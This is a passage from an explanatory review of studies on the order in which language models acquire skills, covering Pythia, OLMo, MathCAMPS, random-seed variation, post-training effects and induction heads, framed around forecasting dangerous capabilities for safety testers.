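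The theorem doesn't establish that models learn individual skills before combinations of them. It gives only lower bounds, so a model may master pairs earlier than the bounds require. The bounds also apply to most skills and most pairs, and they don't compare a given pair with the two skills in it. Suppose 1,000 texts need skill A, and 20 of them also need skill B. A model that gets those 20 right, along with 480 of the others, has 100% competence on the pair but only 50% on A. If the pass mark is 80%, it has acquired the pair before A.

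The graph that Arora and Goyal use connects skills to texts but not to each other, so it doesn't make any skill a prerequisite for another. The only order they derive from it is based on frequency, with combinations of common skills tending to emerge sooner. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) describes a later framework in which models build advanced skills from basic ones, but the framework assumes this hierarchy.

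If a model can perform a task only by combining simpler skills, it must learn those skills first. When errors are independent, 80% accuracy on a task that needs two skills requires about 89% on each, so the model reaches 80% on both skills before it reaches 80% on the task. But a model could also learn the task directly. For example, it could learn to turn "write" into "WRITING" from text in capital letters, without first learning to form "writing" and then capitalise it. Liu and colleagues found that models usually learned combined tasks after their parts.

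### Which orders would carry over to new models

Strict dependence between skills is the best candidate for explaining a universal order. If a task cannot be done without certain parts, no model can learn it before them, whatever its data, size or optimiser. But dependence orders only some skills. Of the 91 tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, 38 combine simpler ones. Even if each of these had three parts, that would directly fix the order of only 114 of the 4,095 possible pairs of tasks. Something else must determine the order of skills that don't depend on each other, such as plurals and capital cities.

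If frequency sets the order, the order depends on the data set. Models from different developers could still share it, because much of their training text comes from the same web, and testers could easily mistake the shared order for a law of learning. An order based on simplicity depends only partly on the data. Networks with the same architecture have the same kinds of resting points whatever they train on, but the strength of the patterns in the data influences what they learn at each one.

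To tell these explanations apart, researchers need models whose training data differ substantially. Suppose a developer adds a large amount of writing about computer security. If frequency sets the order, the new model could learn to find security flaws before it learns many skills that older models learned first. But it could not learn this before learning to read code if finding flaws requires reading code. A skill that a dangerous capability requires is therefore a more reliable warning sign than one that merely came earlier in previous models.

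## Evidence for a shared order across models

Only a few pairs of skills have a guaranteed order because one depends on the other, so researchers have to measure how far models agree on the order of the rest. The earliest studies measured how well models predict particular words at different stages of training, which is simpler than measuring skills.

### Models of different sizes and designs

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) follows six models from Meta's OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and all trained on the same text. It uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, to compare the models at the same stage of learning. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

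The researchers tracked individual tokens after the first tenth of training. By then each model had finished learning some of them, mostly punctuation, prepositions and other small words. Tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model had finished learning had also stopped changing in the larger models, but smaller models were still improving on tokens that the largest model had finished learning. When the researchers plotted these curves against perplexity instead of compute, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped.

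The models also went through similar stages with nonsense. Xia and colleagues generated text to which a small model assigned a higher probability than a large one did, such as a grammatical story whose narrator wakes someone and then finds out that the narrator is still asleep. The probability of such text at first rose during training in every model. It then levelled off in the smallest model and fell in the larger ones.

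Xia and colleagues concluded that models of every size learn the same things in the same order, and that perplexity shows how far each has progressed. But all six models trained on the same text, so its word frequencies could explain the agreement. The evidence on tasks also came mainly from averages. Mean accuracy on 74 BIG-Bench tasks followed perplexity closely at every size, but scores on individual tasks, which a forecaster needs, fluctuated much more.

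Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, varied the data and the architecture as well. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most well-known language models are transformers, which rely on attention. The researchers also trained six small models of each of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry information forward in a running memory, and six transformers for comparison. All 18 models were trained on the same text in the same order.

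They then compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to words with simple statistics of the training text. These included how common a word is, how often it follows the word before it (its bigram probability), and its 5-gram probability, which takes the previous four words into account. Chang, Tu and Bergen had already found, in five runs of a 117-million-parameter model, that predictions first come to resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then those of longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues found the same progression in every model they tested, including Mamba and RWKV. After the first 80 training steps, the predictions of the three designs always correlated at 0.93 or higher.

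The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models usually entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but among models with the GPT-2 architecture, the smaller size entered them earlier.

Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at its peak, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models did little more than reproduce word frequencies. The share explained then fell, but stayed above 50% even in the largest models. It fell most steeply in the largest Pythia models, at the stage when they began to do better than small ones on benchmarks. The three statistics therefore explain a model's predictions best before it has many skills to forecast.

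A progression from short sequences to long ones may also be hard to avoid. A common word appears millions of times in the training data, but most five-word sequences appear rarely, so a model can learn the word's frequency much sooner. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may be the decisive cause. They note that their Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

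The order of the training text seems to matter little for these broad phases. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on text in random order and on text sorted by, for example, word frequency or the age at which people learn the words. The models went through the same sequence of phases either way. Sorting mainly changed which text the models were trained on during each phase.

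### Ninety-one tasks in four families

Liu and colleagues measured the order of skills directly, using 91 tasks and giving credit only for exact answers. Of these tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string of random letters, making a word plural, translating single words between English and French or Spanish, naming a country's capital, adding small numbers and working out whom "she" refers to in a sentence. Some come from a 1976 set of cognitive tests for people. The other 38 tasks chain simple operations together.

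They needed models whose developers had published many checkpoints, and chose nine from four families:

- OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters
- OLMo-3, its successor, with 7 billion
- Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project
- Pythia, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion

They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training. The Pythia runs end at 300 billion.

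Copying came first in every model. Simple string operations, such as capitalizing a letter, also came early, as did finding a fact in a passage and resolving easy pronouns. Plurals and other word forms followed, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the chained tasks came towards the end.

Liu and colleagues found that, with an absolute threshold of 80% accuracy, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. These figures cover all 45 pairs of ten models, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that their description of the study omits. They repeated the analysis under four other criteria for the other nine models (36 pairs).

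| Criterion for acquiring a task | Pairs | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

As a rough guide, two rankings without ties that correlate at 0.81 put about four in five pairs of tasks in the same order, and two that correlate at 0.64 do so for nearly three in four. Because so many tasks are tied, the rankings separate early tasks from late ones much better than they order neighbouring tasks.

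Agreement seems to depend more on how similar two models are in strength than on who made them. The smallest OLMo-2 model correlates at 0.92 with a Pythia model of similar size, but at only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter model from its own family. The lowest correlation, 0.64, is between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model.

Amber and Crystal come closest to testing whether frequency sets the order. They have the same number of parameters, but Amber trained mostly on ordinary prose and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. Their orders correlate at 0.87, so a large change in the data left most of the order intact. However, none of the tasks that Liu and colleagues list involves writing or repairing code, so the comparison leaves out the skills that extra code would most likely bring forward. A few skills could also have moved a lot despite the high correlation,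 as happened in the quantization model.

Agreement was much lower under relative thresholds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak models, which can pass a relative threshold while still getting most answers wrong. They argue that an absolute threshold marks the point where the computation behind a skill starts to work, perhaps because the model has formed a circuit, a group of components that together perform the task. The role of circuits is a conjecture, because the order is based only on scores.

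### Tasks that neither model acquires

Another possible reason for the drop is that the tasks a model never acquires all tie for last in its ranking, which raises the correlation between two models that fail the same tasks.

To calculate the effect for n tasks, suppose that both models fail the same k tasks and acquire the remaining m = n − k in unrelated orders without ties. The acquired tasks have an average rank of (m + 1)/2. The failed tasks all have the rank m + (k + 1)/2, which is n/2 higher. The two rankings share only this gap, so their expected correlation is the fraction of the total variation in ranks that the gap accounts for.

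The gap contributes mkn/4 to the sum of squared deviations from the average rank, and the order among the acquired tasks contributes m(m² − 1)/12. Dividing the first by the total gives

expected ρ = 3kn / (3kn + m² − 1)

For the earlier example, with n = 10 and k = 5, this is 150/174, or 0.86. In the study of 91 tasks, about 40 shared failures would produce a correlation of 0.81 even with no agreement about the other 51.

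One can also work backwards from an overall correlation of 0.81 between two models to estimate how well they agree on the tasks they both acquire.

| Tasks out of 91 that both models fail | Correlation from shared failures alone | Implied correlation among the acquired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0.81 | about 0 |

The size of this effect in the study is unknown. Twelve is a plausible minimum for many of the pairs, because Liu and colleagues left 12 of the 38 chained tasks out of a later analysis. Most of these required spelling a word backwards, and scores on them usually stayed at zero throughout training. The calculation also doesn't account for real pairs of models failing partly different tasks. The researchers have published their data and code, so anyone could measure the effect by recalculating the correlations for only the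 tasks both models acquired.

Shared failures could explain part of the pattern in the results. Two weak models fail many of the same tasks, which would make a small OLMo-2 model resemble a small Pythia model more than it resembles a larger OLMo-2 model. Shared failures could also explain part of the drop in agreement under relative thresholds. If a model's best score on a task is 10%, it never reaches 80% accuracy, so the task goes in last place. Under a relative threshold, the model only has to reach 80% of its best score, or 8% accuracy, so the task gets its own place in the order. With fewer tasks in last place, the models would agree less. Liu and colleagues' explanation also predicts a drop, because the checkpoint at which a model first reaches 8% accuracy may depend mostly on chance.

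The ranking does not order the tasks that no model in the group has acquired, which are the ones a forecaster cares about. For example, when spelling words backwards and the hardest reasoning tasks are beyond every model in the group, the ranking cannot show which of them the next model will learn first.

### Chained tasks and their parts

In one chained task, the model translates "hola" and then spells the result backwards. Liu and colleagues used such tasks to test their prediction that a model would acquire each chained task no earlier than its parts.

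This held in 54 of the 76 reported comparisons. In 19 (weak inversions), the model acquired the chained task before only one of its parts. In the other three (strong inversions), it acquired the chained task before both. If models acquired a chained task and its two parts in random order, without ties, each outcome would occur about 25 times, so the prediction did far better than chance.

This result is weaker evidence that the models built the chained tasks from their parts. A chained task that a model never learns is ranked last, so it counts as a success for the prediction that chained tasks come after their parts. Chained tasks are also generally harder, so a model might learn them later even if it made no use of the parts. The parity experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* controlled for this difficulty with an equally long puzzle made of unrelated parts. Liu and colleagues have no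 comparable control, and it would be difficult to design one for ordinary language.

The inversions matter more for a forecaster. In 22 of the 76 comparisons, there was a stretch of training when a tester would have seen a model pass the chained task while still failing a test of one of its parts. If a model could not do the whole task without being able to do the parts, there would be no inversions.

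Some inversions may come from noisy scores, and others from simple tests that don't quite measure the skill the chained task needs. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. In Liu and colleagues' example of the simple task, the model must give the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", whereas in the chained tasks it must find the first letter of a single word. A model could easily learn to handle single words first, and would then have the skill the chained tasks need while still failing the simple test. Testers who want to use a missing prerequisite as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability would face the same difficulty, and their prerequisites are much harder to identify.

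### Filling in a missing learning curve

Liu and colleagues also asked whether they could use a model's internal activity to predict when it will learn a task. They gave a model several examples of a task, followed by a new question, and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They averaged this activity over many questions to get a list of numbers, called a function vector, that represents the task inside that model. The model probably uses similar computations for tasks with similar vectors, so it may learn them at a similar pace.

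To test this, the researchers hid the scores for one chained task and estimated its learning curve from the others. With the method they used, kernel ridge regression, the estimate is a weighted sum,

estimated accuracy at step t = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

where a₁(t), a₂(t) and so on are the model's accuracies on the other tasks at the same step. The weights come from the function vectors and stay fixed throughout training. Suppose the hidden task gets a weight of 0.6 from one task and 0.4 from another, and the model scores 70% and 50% on them after 200 billion tokens. The estimate for the hidden task at 200 billion tokens is then 62%.

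Estimating the hidden task's accuracy at 300 billion tokens would require the other two scores at 300 billion, and by then one could test the hidden task as well. The method can therefore fill in a missing curve but can't forecast later scores. It also requires a function vector, which Liu and colleagues calculate only from questions that the model answered correctly, so a skill that no model has yet acquired has no vector.

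Within these limits, the estimates were quite good. Liu and colleagues tested 26 chained tasks, and the average R² for each model ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. R² here is the squared correlation between the estimated and actual curves, so it measures only whether they rise and fall together. An estimate exactly 20 points too high at every checkpoint would still have an R² of 1. The average error in accuracy, which does reflect such offsets, was 7 points for the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but almost 20 for the smallest Pythia model, even though their R² values were fairly similar.

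The estimates relied heavily on the other chained tasks. Using only simple tasks raised the average error across the nine models from about 11 points to 24. Yet R² for the largest OLMo-2 model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, which shows that R² is a poor guide to the size of the errors.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the curves of chained tasks share something that the curves of their component tasks lack. This may be because many of the chained tasks are very similar. One of their best estimates, with an R² of 0.99 and an average error under 2 points, was for translating a French word into English and writing it in capitals. The tasks used to make that estimate included the same task with a Spanish word. A new capability at the frontier is unlikely to have such a close match among the tasks that testers already track.

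The researchers propose a more modest use, checking during training whether a model is gaining skills ahead of or behind schedule. A developer could do this with the order alone, by comparing the new model's acquisition points with those of earlier models.

### School mathematics

Schools teach mathematics in a definite order, which gives researchers a ranking of skills that doesn't come from other models. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to generate problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, a curriculum that most American states use. The skills range from comparing numbers up to 10 in kindergarten to solving pairs of equations in eighth grade. Because the program can generate new problems, models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

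The researchers followed the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model through its training. After about 60 billion tokens, it did best at adding and subtracting numbers up to 5, a kindergarten skill. After about 120 billion, it did equally well on two first-grade skills, both word problems with numbers up to 20. This matched the order taught in school, but around the middle of training the model started to become proficient at a sixth-grade skill, working out squares, cubes and other powers. At the end of training, it still scored below 30% on 37 of the 44 skills, including several from lower grades.

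Later tests used checkpoints of OLMo, a stronger model. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that the order in which OLMo acquired mathematical skills correlated with the order in which schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though its training text was shuffled. Ai2 doesn't say how strong the correlation was.

Finished models show a similar pattern. In the main results table of *MathCAMPS*, average accuracy is 91% on first-grade skills and 38% on eighth-grade ones. The rank correlation between a grade and its difficulty for models, calculated from the averages for each grade, is 0.88. Sixth grade is again out of place, at 78%, higher than fourth (70%) or fifth (59%).

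Either dependence between skills or their frequency in text could explain why models learn skills in an order similar to a school curriculum, and the similarity alone can't show which does. Dependence could explain it because curricula teach prerequisites first. Frequency could too, because small sums are more common than equations in ordinary text.

Averages for whole grades hide large differences between models. Mishra and colleagues point to Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2, which have almost the same overall accuracy (62% and 63%). Gemma solved 94% of problems on multiplying large numbers, and phi-2 solved 22%. Gemma solved 19% of problems on comparing two fractions, and phi-2 solved 90%.

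These are scores of finished models, but they still contain information about order. If two models acquire skills in the same order, the less advanced one should have no skill that the other lacks. If a score of 80% counts as acquiring a skill, Gemma can multiply but not compare fractions, while phi-2 can compare fractions but not multiply. The two models must therefore have learned these skills in different orders, unless one of them learned a skill and later lost it.

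Such conflicts may be common. One model was better at every skill in only 23% of the pairs that Mishra and colleagues compared. That figure overstates the disagreement, because each skill had only about 110 problems and many models scored nearly perfectly on the easy skills, so luck often determined which of two models scored higher. But luck cannot explain gaps of more than 70 points in opposite directions.

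## What changes the order: chance, data, size and post-training

Gemma and phi-2 come from different developers, who chose different training data, sizes and methods. Any of these choices, or chance, could have given the two models different orders. To isolate chance, researchers compare runs of the same model that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training.

### Ten runs of the same model

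Baherwani and colleagues examined five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They tested four skills with one prompt each: copying a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had already appeared in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives an object.

Models learned the same skill at widely different times in different runs, and in some runs the smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned skills earlier on average and more reliably. In all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million, the models learned to copy the numbers.

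Even copying appeared at different points in a single model's training, depending on the sequence to be copied. By the end, all ten 410-million-parameter runs could copy the numbers, but only seven could copy every sequence. So when a skill is tested with one prompt, the point at which the model seems to acquire it depends partly on that prompt.

The researchers then looked for what a model lacks just before it acquires a skill. Each attention head has an attention pattern, which determines how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded the patterns of the first checkpoint that passed a test, using the test's prompt, and inserted them one head at a time into the previous checkpoint, which had failed. The 16 patterns that most raised the probability of the right answer, inserted together, recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. The earlier checkpoint could already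 do nearly everything else the task required, and lacked only the right attention patterns.

If so, the timing of a skill depends on a search that involves luck. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so a model with more heads should succeed sooner. In the simplest version of this idea, every head has the same small chance of finding the pattern at each step, so doubling the number of heads halves both the average wait and the spread between runs.

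They studied the search more closely in an artificial task. A small network reads 16 binary digits and must produce 16 more. Each output digit is the parity of three input digits, and the network has to discover which three. Networks learned the output digits suddenly, at different times, and in an order that varied with the random seed.

This is direct evidence that chance can change the order in which skills are learned, but little besides chance could set the order in this task. Every output digit appears in every example, depends on the same number of inputs and can be learned without the others, so no digit has a reason to come first. Skills in ordinary language differ in how often they appear, how simple they are and whether they depend on other skills. For the Pythia models, the researchers report when each skill arrived, but not whether two skills changed places within a run. If the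 late runs were late on every skill, all ten runs could still have the same order.

### Skills that some runs never learn

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the random seed often determined whether a model learned a skill at all. Besides the addition models, they trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, for example changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples were consistent with two rules, the correct one for English and a cruder one based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

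Among 80 models with six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned one of the two rules. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Adding sentences whose structure favours the correct rule led more runs to learn it, but some still learned the wrong rule even when all such sentences favoured the correct one.

Runs that end without learning a skill are a bigger problem for a stable order than runs that learn it late. Suppose 60% of runs learn skill A, 60% learn skill B, and the two outcomes are independent. Then 24% of runs end with A but not B, and another 24% end with B but not A, so no single order fits both groups.

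In the experiment with exam questions, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a trained model 80 times as a substitute for training a large model from scratch 80 times, which would have taken much more compute. They ran it on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. When exam questions made up 10% of the new data, the copies of the smaller model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at or above the level of guessing. All copies of the larger model scored around that level or better. The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak and did not show the split, so a developer watching only that loss would not have known which copies had failed.

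These simulated runs are weaker evidence than the models trained from scratch. All copies of a model kept the lower layers from one original run, so they shared most of what it had learned. Much of what they had to relearn was the answer format. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a damaged model recovers a skill, but it gives little evidence about the order in which an undamaged model would acquire skills.

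### What stays the same between runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results, probably from the same Pythia runs, since the sizes and number of seeds match. The study added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A new seed changed both the starting parameters and the way the text was shuffled into batches. Benchmark accuracy was similar across the runs of each size, except for two 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked and whose scores suddenly dropped.

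The researchers also divided each run into phases according to statistics of its parameters, such as how much the weights varied. In all but the two outliers, the phases followed one another without going back. At 160 million parameters, the timing was very regular too. The second change of phase came at about step 18,000, with a spread of 800 steps, and the third at about 61,000, with a spread of 1,500. (One step processes about 2.1 million tokens.)

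The 410-million-parameter runs were much less regular. Even without the two outliers, their second phase change came at about step 35,000, with a spread of 24,000 steps. The outliers departed from the normal sequence of phases long before their scores suffered, but this did not give a usable early warning. Predicting a run's final performance reliably required at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

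Individual answers varied more between runs than average scores did, so two runs can have the same score while succeeding on different questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 onwards. On a test with four equally popular options, that means two runs chose the same answer to about five questions in eight.

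*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also found that internal structure developed very similarly across four seeds, but the model had only 3 million parameters.

### How often two skills change places

Stable phases and unpredictable skills are compatible, because the chance of a swap depends on how far apart two events are compared with how much each one varies. Suppose that skill A arrives at step 10,000 on average and skill B at step 14,000, and that each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps. If both times follow a bell curve and are independent, the gap between them has an average of 4,000 steps and a standard deviation of

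√(3,000² + 3,000²) ≈ 4,243

B comes first when the gap falls below zero, which is 4,000/4,243 ≈ 0.94 standard deviations below its average. About 17% of a bell curve lies below that point, so this happens in roughly one run in six.

The two skills' arrival times may not be independent. A run that learns slowly could acquire both skills late without changing their order. The table shows how the chance of a swap changes if the arrival times have a correlation of 0.8.

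| Average gap in steps | Chance of a swap, independent times | Chance of a swap, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32% | 15% |
| 4,000 | 17% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 3% | under 0.01% |

The phases of the 160-million-parameter Pythia runs are 43,000 steps apart and their timing varies by 1,500 steps or less, so they should almost never swap order. Skills that arrive a few thousand steps apart could swap often. Finding out how often would require measuring several skills in each of the ten runs and calculating how their arrival times correlate.

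Two runs can have a high rank correlation even when many skills swap places. If ten skills had average arrival times spaced 4,000 steps apart, each with an independent standard deviation of 3,000 steps, the orders in two runs would usually correlate at well above 0.9. But on average, a run would reverse one or two of the nine neighbouring pairs, and fewer than one run in five would follow the average order exactly.

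The average correlation of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found between models is therefore compatible with frequent swaps in order. Their study could not have detected many of these swaps, because the Pythia checkpoints they tested were around 7,000 steps apart and two skills learned 4,000 steps apart would often first appear at the same checkpoint. They also had only one run of each model, so some of the disagreement they attribute to differences between models could come from the random seed.

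Safety testers need to know the order in the run that the developer is training. If B is dangerous and testers use A as its warning sign, they get no advance warning in 17% of runs under the original assumptions. They can reduce this risk by watching several earlier skills. If three skills each arrive at step 10,000 on average, independently of each other and of B, then B comes before all three in about 4% of runs. But the benefit shrinks if the three tend to be late together.

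### Changing the data and the design

Developers can also change the order, either deliberately or as a side effect of another change. If frequency in the training data sets the order, adding text that uses a skill should make the model learn that skill earlier. Training the model on something other than language first can also change the order.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on 2.6 billion tokens of formal logic. From premises such as "P implies Q" and "P", the model had to produce the next step of a proof. They then discarded the parts of the model tied to logical symbols, kept the rest and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained one model on web text alone, one that started with bracket sequences and one that started with simple algorithms such as sorting.

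On 17 of the tasks from the study by Liu and colleagues, the model that started with logic reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model trained on web text alone. It finished at 87%, compared with 77% for the other model. Starting with logic changed the order in which skills appeared less than it changed the speed of learning, at least compared with ordinary training.

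| Models compared | Rank correlation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logic first and web text alone | 0.80 | 14 |
| Brackets first and web text alone | 0.80 | 14 |
| Algorithms first and web text alone | 0.77 | 10 |
| Brackets first and algorithms first | 0.77 | 11 |
| Logic first and brackets first | 0.56 | 15 |
| Logic first and algorithms first | 0.90 | 13 |

The number of tasks differs between pairs, probably because Cheng and colleagues compared only the tasks that both models acquired. If so, shared failures don't inflate these correlations, though they may in the larger study. But a correlation of 0.80 from 14 tasks could reflect a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the 0.56 could reflect one as high as 0.8. Two of the tasks also have only six test questions and one has a single question, so one lucky answer can determine when a model "acquires" such a task.

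Each kind of training had only one full run. Two runs on web text alone might also correlate at 0.80, so starting with logic may not have changed the order at all. A second run on web text alone would have provided a baseline.

Baherwani and colleagues tried a similar method with four seeds, training 160-million-parameter models on bracket sequences or simulated grids of cells before ordinary text. The models learned to complete repeated words earlier, but did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. Speeding up only one of two skills can reverse their order if the skills would otherwise appear close together, but four seeds are too few to tell whether that happened here.

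The number of layers can matter even more. In the artificial task with 16 binary digits, networks with one layer succeeded reliably, whereas networks with 8 or 12 layers did not learn the task within 10,000 steps. The researchers also trained networks on rows of coloured cells that change according to a hidden rule, which the network had to infer from earlier rows. On this task, one layer was not enough and deeper networks did better. The two tasks were never part of the same training run, but depth determined which one a network could learn in the available time. Larger language models usually have more layers as well as more heads, so size may help some skills more than others.

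For full-sized language models, the evidence on data and design concerns final scores, not when models acquire skills. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected the design choices behind 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. (Some of the same researchers later ran the study of 91 tasks.) They first predicted each model's benchmark scores from its parameter and training token counts alone. Adding details of its architecture and data improved the predictions on all 12 benchmarks, by a relative 3% to 28%.

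Performance on language and programming tasks was best balanced when code made up 15% to 25% of the training data. Above that range, models trained on more code tended to do better at programming but worse on language tasks. Two models trained with the same compute could therefore each be ahead on a different kind of task, as Gemma and phi-2 were in mathematics, and no single order of skills would fit both.

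These are correlations among models that differ in many ways at once, so they do not show what would happen if a developer changed only the amount of code. The comparison of Amber and Crystal comes closer to such a test, but it left out programming skills, which matter most for cyberattacks.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

All acquisition orders measured so far come from pretraining, but frontier models also go through extensive post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely, and some is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Either could preserve the order from pretraining, extend it or rearrange it.

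Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) made the closest study of order in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*. They used a number game in which a model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, and sorted solutions by which side of the final operation contains most of the calculation. The two sides are balanced in (2 + 4) × (9 − 5) = 24. Most of the calculation is on the left in (2 + 3 × 4) ÷ 7 = 2 and on the right in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24.

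Under reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned balanced solutions most easily and usually struggled most when the work was on the right. In the smallest model, solutions with division as the final operation were correct 88% of the time if balanced, 77% if the work was on the left and 61% if it was on the right. The researchers had given every pattern about the same share of the training puzzles, so frequency in those puzzles can't explain the difference. They suggest that solutions with the work on the right are hard because the model must write "8 ÷" before it has worked out what to divide by.

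The order varied slightly with model size. When the final operation was subtraction, the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with the work on the right (86%) than on the left (84%), while the two smaller models were more accurate with it on the left. More importantly, supervised fine-tuning on the same game produced a different order. Park and colleagues conclude that the order they found comes from reinforcement learning rather than from the task. A forecaster would then need to know how a developer will post-train a model, as well as which skills the model already has.

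Skills still seemed to depend on simpler ones. In another experiment, the researchers removed every solution based on one three-number pattern, a division followed by an addition, from the training puzzles, along with solutions that extended the pattern to four numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned these patterns, and the three-number version appeared before the longer ones built on it.

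A model that has every component skill may still fail to learn to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small language models on artificial tasks that chain simple operations. Some checkpoints could perform every operation reliably, but reinforcement learning did not teach them to chain the operations because they never produced a complete correct solution that the algorithm could reward. After modest training on worked examples of combined operations, the models occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them a great deal.

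Post-training can magnify differences that ordinary tests don't detect. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts at each of two tasks during post-training. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at the first, the training algorithm has about 100 successes to reinforce. If it succeeds once in ten million attempts at the second, the algorithm will almost certainly have none. Before post-training, the model would probably score zero on a 100-question test of either task, so testers would rank the tasks as tied. Afterwards, it might have mastered the first and made no progress on the second.

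The choice of training tasks also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on separate skills with reinforcement learning on tasks that chain different skills. Training on the separate skills gave little or no improvement on the chained tasks. Models trained on the chained tasks clearly improved at them, and became about as good at the separate skills as models trained on those skills directly. Two developers who start from the same pretrained model could therefore end up with models that differ in whether they can do the chained tasks.

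There is little direct evidence on whether post-training preserves the order in which models acquire skills. These experiments use small models and narrow tasks, mostly arithmetic and artificial chains. None of them post-trains several models with known acquisition orders and then measures a broad set of skills again.

This gap matters most for dangerous capabilities that developers can train directly. A program can check whether code runs or whether an attack on a practice system succeeds, so developers can train both skills with reinforcement learning. Rewarding such tasks could make a skill appear earlier than it did in any previous model. Testers should then check for it during post-training, even if the skills that used to precede it are still missing.

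## Forecasting a skill within a training run

If a developer changes the training data or the post-training, skills may not appear in the same order as in earlier models. Testers who can inspect a model's internal workings might also get warning from a precursor, a measurable change inside the model that comes before a skill appears in its behaviour. Researchers understand one precursor well, the one that comes before the ability to repeat a sequence from earlier in the text.

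### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions Marta Kowalczyk once, and "Marta" appears again a page later. "Kowalczyk" is now a likely next word, even if the name never occurred in the training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. If each name is a single token, the steps are:

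1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The model's internal record for "Kowalczyk" now includes the fact that "Marta" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Marta", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token whose record matches, which is "Kowalczyk", and raises the probability that it comes next.

An attention head compares only the information stored at two tokens. Without the first step, nothing stored at "Kowalczyk" would connect it to "Marta", so the second step would fail. The previous-token head is therefore a prerequisite in an ordinary transformer, not just something that tends to come first.

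The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, so researchers can detect induction heads using random text. They run the model on a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measure how much attention each head gives, during the copy, to the token that followed the current one in the original. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models during training. Induction heads formed abruptly in models with at least two layers, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and never formed in ordinary one-layer models.

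In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Beforehand, their loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 below their loss on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 below, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

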